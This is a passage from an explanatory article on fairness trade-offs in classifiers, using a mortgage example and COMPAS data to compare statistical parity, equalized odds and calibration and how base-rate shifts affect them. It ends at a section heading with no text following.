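A bank that has only the equal-error model's outputs and its applicants' ages could equalize the selection rates by changing some outputs at random, a kind of adjustment that Hardt and colleagues allow in their own method. The bank could raise the rate for young workers to 43.3 per cent by approving another 187 of the 1,320 it had rejected, but only about 8 of those 187 would repay. Alternatively, it could lower the rate for experienced workers to 34 per cent by withdrawing 560 approvals, about 300 of them from people who would have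 repaid.

The bank might instead require equal selection rates and equal PPVs, but not equal error rates. Garg and colleagues show that the groups' TPRs must then be inversely proportional to their base rates. Since experienced workers repay 3.3 times as often as young ones, their TPR can be at most 0.3, even if the bank approves every young worker who would repay. The bank would have to reject at least 1,400 of the 2,000 experienced workers who would repay.

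Equal selection rates can also come about by chance, under a single threshold that ignores the group. In another of Garg and colleagues' examples, a score sorts borrowers into three levels, at which 40, 50 and 75 per cent repay, in both groups:

| Share who repay at this level | Orange borrowers | Blue borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 75% | 40 | 20 |

The base rates are 56 per cent for the orange group and 51 per cent for the blue group. If the lender approves the top two levels, it approves 60 of the 100 people in each group and satisfies statistical parity. The error rates are then unequal, as the theorem requires. The TPR is 71 per cent for the orange group and 69 per cent for the blue group, and the FPRs are 45 and 51 per cent. If the lender approves only the top level, it approves 40 orange borrowers and 20 blue ones, which breaks parity. Unequal base rates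 are therefore certain to break statistical parity only when the classifier is informative and has equal error rates. Otherwise the result depends on the threshold and how each group's scores are distributed.

### The smallest error that statistical parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, asked how accurate a classifier can be if it satisfies statistical parity. They measured accuracy by the overall error rate, the share of everyone in a group whom the classifier gets wrong. They proved that under statistical parity the two groups' overall error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates:

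error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

A classifier must make mistakes if the share of a group it selects, q, differs from the group's base rate, p. If 10 per cent of a group will repay a loan and the bank approves 30 per cent of the group, at least 20 per cent of the group are false positives. If the bank approves fewer people than will repay, there are at least as many false negatives as the shortfall. Each group's error rate is therefore at least |p − q|. Under statistical parity both groups have the same q, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

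In the mortgage example the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.233, so at least one group has an error rate of 11.7 per cent or more. This holds even for a bank that knows exactly who will repay. Such a bank could approve a third of each group: all 2,000 experienced workers who will repay, all 200 young workers who will, and 467 young workers who won't. It could instead approve a tenth of each group and turn away 1,400 experienced workers who would have repaid. The error rates sum to 0.233 in both cases, but the first option involves a third as many mistakes. A bank that wanted the fewest mistakes overall would therefore make them all in the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon point out that the error rate for the whole population can stay low while the minority's is high. Under the first option, the bank would make the wrong decision for about 6 per cent of all applicants and 23 per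 cent of the young ones.

In the longer journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) call the result "a certain uncertainty principle in fairness". They also construct a randomized classifier that satisfies statistical parity with the smallest possible error, given the best unconstrained classifier for each group.

The bound matters most for very accurate models. The equal-error model is wrong about 30 per cent of the time in each group, so its error rates sum to 0.60, and the bound alone doesn't show that moving to statistical parity would make it less accurate. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for classifiers that only come close to parity, in which the minimum falls by the remaining gap in selection rates. If the bank accepts a gap of 5 percentage points, the minimum falls from 0.233 to 0.183.

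Researchers tested the trade-off on data from the 1994 United States census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned at least 50,000 dollars a year, as 31.0 per cent of the men and 11.3 per cent of the women did. A second network predicted each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and the training penalized the first network when those predictions were accurate. The researchers then increased the weight of that penalty.

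| Weight of the penalty | Gap in selection rates | Error rate for everyone | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.159 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 |

Error rose as the penalty grew, as Zhao and Gordon expected. A penalty weight of 5 removed five sixths of the gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error rate. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points but barely changed the gap.

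Before any penalty was applied, the network's selection gap was 0.189, nearly as large as the base-rate gap of 0.197. If its error rates had been equal for men and women, the gap formula would give a TPR − FPR of 0.96, and a classifier with that value misclassifies at most 4 per cent of people. The network misclassified about 15.7 per cent, so its TPR, its FPR or both must have differed between men and women.

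## When unequal base rates break equalized odds

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds even when base rates are unequal. In the equal-error model, experienced workers repay more than three times as often as young workers, yet the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups. But when base rates differ and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, an imperfect model has unequal error rates, with few exceptions.

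### The calibrated model

Suppose the bank knows only whether an applicant has a steady income. Among both young and experienced workers, 55 per cent of applicants with a steady income will repay, and 5 per cent of those without one will. The groups differ only in how many people have a steady income: 3,400 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of the 2,000 young ones. The base rates are therefore still one third and one tenth.

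The bank approves everyone with a steady income, which gives these results:

| | Experienced, repaid | Experienced, did not repay | Young, repaid | Young, did not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,870 | 1,530 | 110 | 90 |
| No | 130 | 2,470 | 90 | 1,710 |

| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share of rejected applicants who would repay | 0.05 | 0.05 |
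| TPR | 0.935 | 0.55 |
| FPR | 0.3825 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.567 | 0.10 |

This calibrated model never uses age, and a yes or a no implies the same chance of repayment for everyone. But an experienced worker who would repay has a 93.5% chance of getting a yes, while a young worker who would repay has a 55% chance. Ninety of the 200 young repayers have no steady income, and the bank can't tell them apart from the 1,710 young workers without one who would not repay. Only 130 of the 2,000 experienced repayers lack a steady income.

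In symbols, with X for the features, the calibrated model relies on the condition

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X)

A person's group affects which features they are likely to have, but once the bank knows the features, the group gives no further information about repayment. The equal-error model relies on the reverse condition, that once repayment is known, the group gives no further information about the features, or P(X | Y, S) = P(X | Y).

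Bargh and colleagues suppose that experienced workers repay more often only because of their finances. If so, a young and an experienced worker with the same finances are equally likely to repay. This explanation fits the calibrated model, which fails equalized odds, better than it fits the equal-error model. The calibrated model ignores age, although it isn't "independent" of age in their sense because its ROC curve differs between the groups.

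The selection rates are also much further apart than in the equal-error model. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and rejected members. With r for the share of rejected applicants who would repay,

p = q × PPV + (1 − q) × r

If PPV and r are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁) / (PPV − r)

The base rates differ by 23.3 percentage points and PPV − r is 0.5, so the selection rates differ by 46.7 points. Under equal predictive values, the selection-rate gap is larger than the base-rate gap and shrinks as the model improves. The reverse happens under equal error rates.

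### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova found an equation that connects a group's error rates with its base rate and PPV. Among the people a classifier approves, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives, so

FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

In a group of N people, there are N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. Putting these into the equation and solving for the FPR gives

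FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The first factor is the odds of repayment, which are 1 to 2 for experienced workers and 1 to 9 for young ones. The calibrated model's figures satisfy the equation:

- Experienced: 0.5 × 0.818 × 0.935 = 0.3825
- Young: 0.111 × 0.818 × 0.55 = 0.05

The identity holds for every binary classifier that has at least one true positive. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the middle factor is the same for both but the first factor differs, so their TPRs and FPRs can't both be equal. In the mortgage example, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be 4.5 times as high for experienced workers as for young ones. The bank could still equalize one of the two rates and let the other differ.

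A classifier that makes no false positives is an exception. Its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, and its TPRs can also be equal. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine an employer who hires half of the qualified people of each sex and nobody else. This employer satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity despite unequal base rates. But 8 of the 12 rejected men are qualified, compared with 1 of the 19 rejected women. If rejected people must also be equally likely to be qualified in both groups, only a perfect classifier meets all the requirements.

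### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They combine calibration within groups with two other conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The second exception is not very useful by itself, since a score can then satisfy all three by being the same for everybody.

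If the bank turns the calibrated model's outputs into scores of 0.55 and 0.05, the scores are calibrated within groups but fail both balance conditions. Among repayers, the average score is 0.52 for experienced applicants and 0.33 for young ones. Among non-repayers, it is 0.24 for experienced applicants and 0.08 for young ones.

A short proof uses a relation that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, present geometrically. The average of a calibrated score over a whole group equals the group's base rate. With a₁ for the average score among repayers and a₀ for the average among non-repayers, this means that p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀ = p, or

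(1 − p) × a₀ = p × (1 − a₁)

The left side is the score that non-repayers receive, which would be zero with perfect prediction. The right side is the amount by which repayers fall short of a score of 1. If both groups have the same a₀ and a₁ and prediction is imperfect, the equation fixes the odds p / (1 − p) at a₀ / (1 − a₁), so the groups must also have the same base rate. Groups with different base rates can therefore share a₀ and a₁ only if a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. On a graph of a₀ against 1 − a₁, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, and when base rates differ the two lines meet only at the origin.

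The proof applies to any score, whether it comes from a model that uses the sensitive attribute, a model that ignores it, or a loan officer's own estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a broader version. They consider three things that can be the same in both groups: the distribution of scores, the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and the outcome rate among people with the same score. When base rates differ, no score with any predictive value can satisfy two of these conditions unless it predicts perfectly. They note that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s. The subject attracted much wider attention in 2016 because of COMPAS.

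### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates, where the false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR:

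| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (score of 5 or more) | 59% | 35% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, who had the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, since a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

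Chouldechova checked both arguments on the same data. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed by race across the range of cutoffs. Some critics had argued that ProPublica's cutoff was too low and suggested 7, but a large gap in error rates remained at that cutoff.

The two sides were measuring different things, and COMPAS could not have passed both tests with base rates of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If both groups had had its overall TPR of 63 per cent and FPR of 32 per cent, a higher-risk score would have been right for 67 per cent of the black defendants who received one and 56 per cent of the white ones, so judges would have had a reason to treat the same score as more serious for a black defendant.

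ProPublica's data contain a processing error that affects some of these figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects it, which lowers the share of all defendants who reoffended within two years from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction also changes the PPVs but has little effect on the FPR and FNR. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, although the base rates in the table are probably too high.

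### Which group has the higher error rates

Chouldechova's identity shows that at least one error rate must differ between groups when PPVs are equal and base rates differ, but not which rate or in which direction. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) obtains more definite results from two assumptions about the score.

The first assumption is monotonic calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of group, and that higher scores go with higher outcome rates. The score doesn't have to be a probability, so the assumption can apply to COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10.

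The second condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds if the share of one group with a given score, divided by the share of the other group with that score, never falls as the score rises. In the calibrated model, 43 per cent of experienced workers and 90 per cent of young ones have the low score, a ratio of about 0.5. For the high score, the shares are 57 and 10 per cent, a ratio of 5.7, so the property holds.

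Under these assumptions, when base rates differ, Camp proves that at every threshold that selects some people but not everyone, the group with the higher base rate has

- a higher selection rate
- a higher TPR
- a higher FPR
- a PPV that is equal or higher
- an equal or higher share of people with the outcome among those who get a no.

Neither error rate can then be equal across the groups. In lending, the group with the higher base rate benefits, because more of its members get loans whether or not they will repay. But when the outcome is rearrest, the group with the higher base rate has more people wrongly marked as dangerous.

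Camp also proves minimum sizes for the gaps. With H for the group with the higher base rate and L for the other, at least one of these must hold:

FNR(L) / FNR(H) ≥ p(H) / p(L)

FPR(H) / FPR(L) ≥ (1 − p(L)) / (1 − p(H))

A similar pair of bounds applies to the shares of each group that get a yes and a no. The calibrated model exceeds both error-rate bounds. The false negative rate for young workers is 6.9 times that for experienced workers, against a bound of 3.3, and the false positive rate for experienced workers is 7.7 times that for young workers, against a bound of 1.35.

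Camp then checked the assumptions on the COMPAS data. The scores were approximately calibrated, and the ratio of black to white defendants rose with the score. Applied to ProPublica's counts, the bounds look like this:

| | Observed ratio | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, white to black | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| FPR, black to white | 1.91 | 1.25 |
| Share with a score of 5 or more, black to white | 1.69 | 1.31 |
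| Share with a score below 5, white to black | 1.58 | 1.25 |

All four ratios are well above their bounds. The difference in base rates guarantees a gap, but much of the gap's size depends on how the scores are spread within each group.

The second assumption is necessary, as the credit example from Garg and colleagues shows. Its three score levels are calibrated, but the ratio between the groups is not monotone. The orange group has as many people as the blue group at the lowest level, half as many at the middle level and twice as many at the top. The orange group has the higher base rate, but its FPR is lower when the lender approves the top two levels. Such cases may be uncommon, since Camp cites work by Gaebler and Goel that found a monotone ratio in models of recidivism, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions.

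An organisation could remove one of the gaps by setting a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a calibrated risk score and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. It equalizes the false positive rates by lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate, which raises that group's rate to 26.9 per cent. If the score were used to decide who stays in jail, this change would equalize the rates by jailing more people who would not have offended.

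### People far from the threshold

Error rates can also change while the model and its treatment of each person stay the same. Camp imagines a county with the same defendants as the COMPAS data, plus many more black residents whom the police arrest for minor offences. These additional defendants are mostly low-risk, so the distribution of risk among black defendants becomes similar to that among white defendants, and the two groups' error rates become similar too.

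ProPublica's counts show how this could work for the FPR. Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 (45 per cent) had a higher-risk score. Suppose the police had also arrested another 1,637 black residents for trivial offences, and all of them had low scores and no later arrests. The FPR would then fall to 805 out of 3,432, or 23 per cent, the same as for white defendants. An auditor looking only at FPRs would conclude that COMPAS had become fair, although the original defendants' scores would be unchanged and the only difference would be 1,637 unnecessary arrests.

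If the police also stopped arresting white residents for minor offences, white defendants could end up with the higher FPR. An auditor might then conclude that the tool was biased against white people in a county whose police discriminated against black people.

This problem is called infra-marginality. A decision rule separates people by whether their risk is above or below a threshold, but the false positive and false negative rates average over everyone with a given outcome, including people whose risk is so low or so high that no reasonable threshold would change their result. Two groups can therefore face the same threshold and have different error rates because one has more people far from it.

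Camp concludes that these rates have an "extremely limited" ability to quantify unfairness where risk distributions differ. A medical example supports this. If a clinic screens patients whose risk of a disease is above a low threshold, the lower-risk group will have a higher FNR, because a larger share of its cases occurs among people with low risk scores. To equalize the FNRs, the clinic would have to screen fewer people in the higher-risk group or more in the lower-risk group, even though the higher-risk group needs screening more.

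Infra-marginality makes error rates poor evidence that a rule holds one group to a stricter standard, but it doesn't make the errors harmless. In the hypothetical county, 805 black defendants still have misleading scores, and they would gain nothing from the lower false positive rate. Camp also warns against using the result as a reason not to check algorithms for harm.

### How much unfairness must remain

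Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out a score that meets all three of their fairness conditions, but real scores miss the conditions by different amounts. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate what those amounts must add up to. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. For example, 60 per cent of all people with a score of 60 per cent have the outcome, though the rate may be higher in one group and lower in the other.

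They measure two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. The identity is

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(S = experienced | Y = 1) − P(S = experienced | Y = 0)]

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). The term in brackets is the experienced workers' share of all repayers minus their share of all non-repayers. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

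Both terms on the left are weighted sums. The weight for each outcome or score is the fraction of the population with that outcome or score, multiplied by s × (1 − s), where s is the share of those people who are experienced workers. Differences therefore count most where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The proof splits the covariance between group and outcome twice, once by score and once by outcome.

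In the mortgage example, experienced workers are 2,000 of the 2,200 repayers and 4,000 of the 5,800 non-repayers, so the term in brackets is 0.909 − 0.690 = 0.219. To apply the identity to a yes/no classifier, Elzayn and Goldin replace each answer with the repayment rate among everyone who gets it. For the equal-error model, these scores are 0.47 for a yes and 0.14 for a no. The two models then compare as follows:

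| | MSE | Total | Imbalance | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.138 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Equal-error model | 0.173 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |

Each model's unfairness is all of one kind. The equal-error model has the larger total because its predictions are less accurate. If a bank adjusts a model while keeping its MSE unchanged and the model calibrated overall, the bank can only reduce one kind of unfairness by increasing the other. If the adjustment makes the model less accurate, the total unfairness grows.

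Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets. As they gave the COMPAS models more features, the MSE and the total both fell. When existing methods for reducing bias improved one measure, they tended to worsen another and increase the total. Elzayn and Goldin infer that accuracy and fairness are complements in binary prediction, although accuracy can conflict with a particular measure of fairness.

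The total is a poor measure of the harm a model does. Unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other, so a model with large gaps could have a small total. The total also gives little weight to repayers, because there are few of them and most are experienced. In the calibrated model, the gap in average scores is larger among repayers (0.19) than among non-repayers (0.17), but repayers account for only 0.004 of the total of 0.030. Young workers who would repay but are refused have the strongest complaint, yet they hardly affect the total.

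With more than two possible outcomes, the impossibility result does not always hold. Elzayn and Goldin give an example that fits a bank predicting what fraction of a loan each borrower will repay. The fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bank knows only whether a borrower's fraction will be above one half. It predicts 0.75 for those above and 0.25 for those below. One group makes up 90 per cent of the borrowers above one half and 10 per cent of those below, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the fraction repaid. The groups then repay very different fractions on average, but the bank's imperfect predictions are calibrated and balanced in both groups.

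### Combining calibrated scores with equal error rates

A bank that equalizes its model's error rates across groups creates a problem for the people who use the model's output. In *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, Morgan and Pass (2019) consider a decision-maker who sees both the classifier's output and the person's group, and who cares only about being right. They prove that unless base rates are nearly equal or the features allow perfect prediction, either the output's distribution differs between groups among people with the same outcome, or there are decisions in which the decision-maker does better by discriminating. For example, a loan officer might distrust the equal-error model's yes when the applicant is young.

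One response is to keep the score calibrated and relax equalized odds. Pleiss and colleagues show that a calibrated score can satisfy one of the two balance conditions, such as equal average scores among non-repayers, but generally not both. Their method makes the better-served group's scores less informative by replacing the scores of randomly selected members with the group's base rate. They find this unsatisfactory because chance decides whose information the model withholds.

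Even this method fails in the mortgage example. Young repayers average a score of 0.325, but experienced repayers would average 0.333 even if the bank withheld information about every experienced worker and gave them all a score of one third. Among non-repayers, giving every young worker a score of 0.10 would leave their average far below the experienced non-repayers' average of 0.24. The bank would need better information about its applicants to satisfy either condition.

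In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) avoid the theorems in another way. They require calibration only from the score, and equal error rates only from the yes/no decision made by applying a single cutoff to it. Kleinberg and colleagues impose every condition on the score, while Chouldechova imposes them all on the yes/no decision.

The equal-error model's decisions can come from such a score. Suppose the bank gives each applicant the repayment rate among people of the same age group who got the same answer:

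| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Got a yes | 0.538 | 0.206 |
| Got a no | 0.176 | 0.045 |

These scores are calibrated in both groups. Applying a cutoff of 0.2 reproduces the model's decisions exactly, so the error rates are still equal across the groups. A loan officer who trusts the scores has no reason to consider an applicant's age.

This works only for cutoffs above 0.176 and up to 0.206. At 0.25, nobody in the young group would qualify. Reich and Vijaykumar prove the general condition: in each group, the share of people who have the outcome must be at least the cutoff among those approved and below the cutoff among those rejected. If a false positive costs k times as much as a false negative, the best cutoff is k / (k + 1), so a cutoff of 0.2 suits a bank that considers a bad loan a quarter as costly as turning away a good borrower. Most lenders would probably consider the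 bad loan more costly. Better data can widen the range of workable cutoffs because they allow equal error rates at a higher TPR and a lower FPR.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54 and removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Calibrated scores therefore did not make the gaps that ProPublica found inevitable, unless the labels also had to have equal predictive values.

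The second test used an American household survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The two groups were people with more and less education, and the imagined lender approved only people who scored above about 0.9. This time the method equalized the TPRs and let the FPRs differ.

| | Lender's loss | TPR, more educated | TPR, less educated | FPR, more educated | FPR, less educated |
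|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate score | 0.517 | 0.795 | 0.661 | 0.341 | 0.255 |
| All features, calibrated score with equal TPRs | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.299 | 0.339 |
| Without sensitive features | 0.591 | 0.603 | 0.518 | 0.202 | 0.230 |

Equalizing the true positive rates (TPRs) raised the lender's loss by about 3 per cent and made creditworthy people with more education less likely to get a loan. Leaving out the sensitive features raised the loss by 14 per cent and lowered both groups' TPRs without equalizing them.

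The method has other drawbacks. It changes some scores at random, so people with identical records can receive different ones. When it equalizes both error rates, it leaves the predictive values unequal, as follows from Chouldechova's identity. It also calculates scores separately for each group. In the table of mortgage scores, every value belongs to only one age group, so the score reveals an applicant's age group. A bank that has to keep age out of its model can't use the method.

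## What happens when base rates change between testing and use

A bank tests its model on past applicants and then uses it on new ones, who may repay at different rates. For example, a recession may put many young workers out of work while most experienced workers keep their jobs. Developers can also create such a difference if they add or remove cases to get enough examples of a rare outcome. When base rates change by different amounts in different groups, a model can pass a fairness test before the bank adopts it and fail the same test afterwards.

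### Group-conditional prior shift

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a simple version of this problem. They assume that the base rate, which statisticians also call the prior, can change within each group. But people with a given outcome in a given group must have the same mix of features as before:

P(X | Y, S) in use = P(X | Y, S) in testing

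In their medical example, a hospital's model for predicting a disease satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023, environmental factors had made the disease much more common in one group. If the disease still causes the same symptoms in that group, the shift fits the definition. In lending, an economic downturn might raise one group's default rate more than another's. This shift fits the definition if, within each group, people who repay have the same kinds of financial records as earlier repayers, and people who default have the same kinds as earlier defaulters.

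The condition compares each group with itself at two times, so the groups don't have to resemble each other. A disease may cause different symptoms in men and women, as long as women's symptoms are the same in 2023 as in 2019.

Suppose the bank tests the equal-error model on data in which 30 per cent of each age group repaid. The model approves 70 per cent of repayers and 30 per cent of everyone else, so in each group it approves

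0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent

Half of the approved applicants in each group repay. The model therefore passes statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

The bank then uses the model on the mortgage population, where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay. It now approves 43.3 per cent of experienced workers and 34 per cent of young ones. Of those approved, 54 per cent of the experienced workers and 21 per cent of the young ones repay. The model still passes equalized odds but fails the other two tests, although it has not changed.

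### Why equalized odds carries over

A fixed rule approves applicants with certain combinations of features. A group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) depend only on how common those combinations are among its repayers and non-repayers, respectively. Under group-conditional prior shift, the share of repayers in each group can change, but the mix of features among repayers and among non-repayers can't. Each group's TPR and FPR therefore don't change.

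This holds at every threshold, so each group's ROC curve also stays the same. Violations carry over too, so if the groups' TPRs were 5 percentage points apart in testing, they will be 5 points apart in use.

The selection rate does depend on the number of repayers. If a group's base rate changes from p to p′, its selection rate changes by

q′ − q = (p′ − p) × (TPR − FPR)

For the equal-error model, TPR − FPR is 0.4. The experienced workers' base rate is 3.3 points higher in use than in testing, so their selection rate rises by 1.3 points. The young workers' base rate is 20 points lower, so their selection rate falls by 8 points.

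The positive predictive value (PPV) also changes. Chouldechova's identity, rearranged, gives the odds that an approved applicant will repay:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The last factor stays at 7/3 for the equal-error model. Among young workers, the odds of repayment fall from 3:7 in testing to 1:9 in use, so the odds among approved young workers fall from 1:1 to 7:27. The gap between the groups' PPVs grows from zero to 33 percentage points, much more than the gap in selection rates does. Asiaee and Aryan warn that a small change in base rates can change PPV a lot, especially if the FPR is high.

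### When statistical parity can survive

If a model satisfies statistical parity both before and after the base rates change, both groups' selection rates must have changed by the same amount. With 0 for experienced workers and 1 for young ones, this means

(p₀′ − p₀) × (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (p₁′ − p₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

Asiaee and Aryan conclude that statistical parity no longer holds after base rates change, unless the model is uninformative or the changes offset each other exactly. For the equal-error model, TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, so both base rates would have to rise or fall by the same number of percentage points to preserve parity. If only one group's base rate changes, parity still holds only if the model can't distinguish repayers from non-repayers in that group.

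Parity does not always survive when both base rates change in the same proportion, although a remark in the paper suggests that it also survives in this case. In the mortgage example, the classifier at point C approves 30 per cent of each group when the base rates are one third and one tenth. If both base rates halve, it approves 20 per cent of experienced workers and 28 per cent of young ones.

Chouldechova's identity implies that a model with some false positives in each group maintains predictive parity (equal PPVs) only if the odds of repayment change by the same factor in both groups.

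### Experiments with artificial shifts

Asiaee and Aryan checked their results on synthetic data with two groups and two features. They trained a model with base rates of 0.3 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, then tested it on populations with base rates ranging from 0.1 and 0.7 to the reverse. Within each group, the distribution of features for each outcome stayed the same.

The equalized-odds gap, which adds the difference in TPRs to the difference in FPRs, stayed near 0.03 throughout. The gap in selection rates was near zero when the two groups had equal base rates and rose to more than 0.2 at the largest shift. Both results matched the formulas. The data were designed to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment confirms the algebra but can't show how often real shifts satisfy the assumption.

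Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found the same pattern in real data with artificially shifted base rates. They trained models on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on data with up to 75 per cent of one group's positive cases removed.

| What the training aimed at | Equalized-odds gap, equal base rates | Equalized-odds gap, largest shift | Selection-rate gap, equal base rates | Selection-rate gap, largest shift |
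|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Statistical parity | – | – | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Under group-conditional prior shift, a model whose error rates differ between groups in testing will have the same differences in use. Parikh and colleagues also trained models on chest X-rays after removing half of the women who had the condition being diagnosed. An ordinary model for edema, a build-up of fluid, had an equalized-odds gap of 0.10. Training the model to give similar results for men and women with the same diagnosis reduced the gap to 0.02, with almost no loss in its ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A hospital that adopted the ordinary model would keep the larger gap under this kind of shift, however common edema became among its patients.

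A model can lose its calibration when a group's base rate changes between testing and use. A group's calibrated scores must average to its base rate, so a model calibrated on data where a disease is common in one group gives that group higher scores on average. If the disease then becomes less common in that group, the scores are too high.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) shows how severe the effects of a change in base rates can be. The groups were chest X-rays with and without a drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the training data, a drain appeared in three quarters of the images with a collapsed lung and one quarter of those without. In the test data, a collapsed lung was equally common with and without a drain.

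When one model scored patients with a collapsed lung but no drain against patients with a drain but no collapsed lung, it gave the sick patient the higher score in only 23 per cent of pairs, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores as if collapsed lungs were equally common in patients with and without drains, and the figure rose to 73 per cent. But for pairs in which only the sick patient had a drain, the correction lowered the figure from over 99 to 73 per cent, because the drain had made those pairs easy to rank.

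### The same base rates, different results

Base rates can also change because the mix of features changes. The calibrated model approves everyone with a steady income. In both groups, 55 per cent of people with a steady income repay, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Suppose the bank tests this model on data in which half of each group has a steady income. The base rate is then 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 30 per cent in both groups, as in the test of the equal-error model.

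Before the bank starts using the model, many young workers lose their steady incomes and some experienced workers gain them. The base rates become one tenth and one third, as in the earlier example. A person with a given income status is as likely to repay as before.

| | Testing, both groups | Use, experienced | Use, young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-error model: TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Equal-error model: FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
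| Equal-error model: selection rate | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Equal-error model: PPV | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated model: TPR | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Calibrated model: FPR | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Calibrated model: selection rate | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Calibrated model: PPV | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both models pass all three tests at first, and the base rates then change in the same way for both. The equal-error model still satisfies equalized odds but loses predictive parity, while the calibrated model does the opposite. An auditor who knows only the old and new base rates therefore can't predict which of these two tests a model will fail. The auditor also needs to know whether the shift preserved the distribution of features among people with the same outcome or the chance of repayment among people with the same features.

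Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, apply the same distinction to differences between groups at a single time. They consider six ways in which groups can differ and examine how the most accurate predictor would perform in each. That predictor is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only if it does not use group membership and people with the same outcome have the same mix of features in every group, as in the equal-error model.

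Pfohl and colleagues test whether differences in features explain a performance gap between groups. They reweight the whole population to match one group's features, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. In American survey data divided by race and ethnicity, differences in features explained more of the gaps when the model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 than when it predicted whether a person had public health insurance. Two predictions from the same survey can therefore call for different assumptions.

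### Two medical models in new settings

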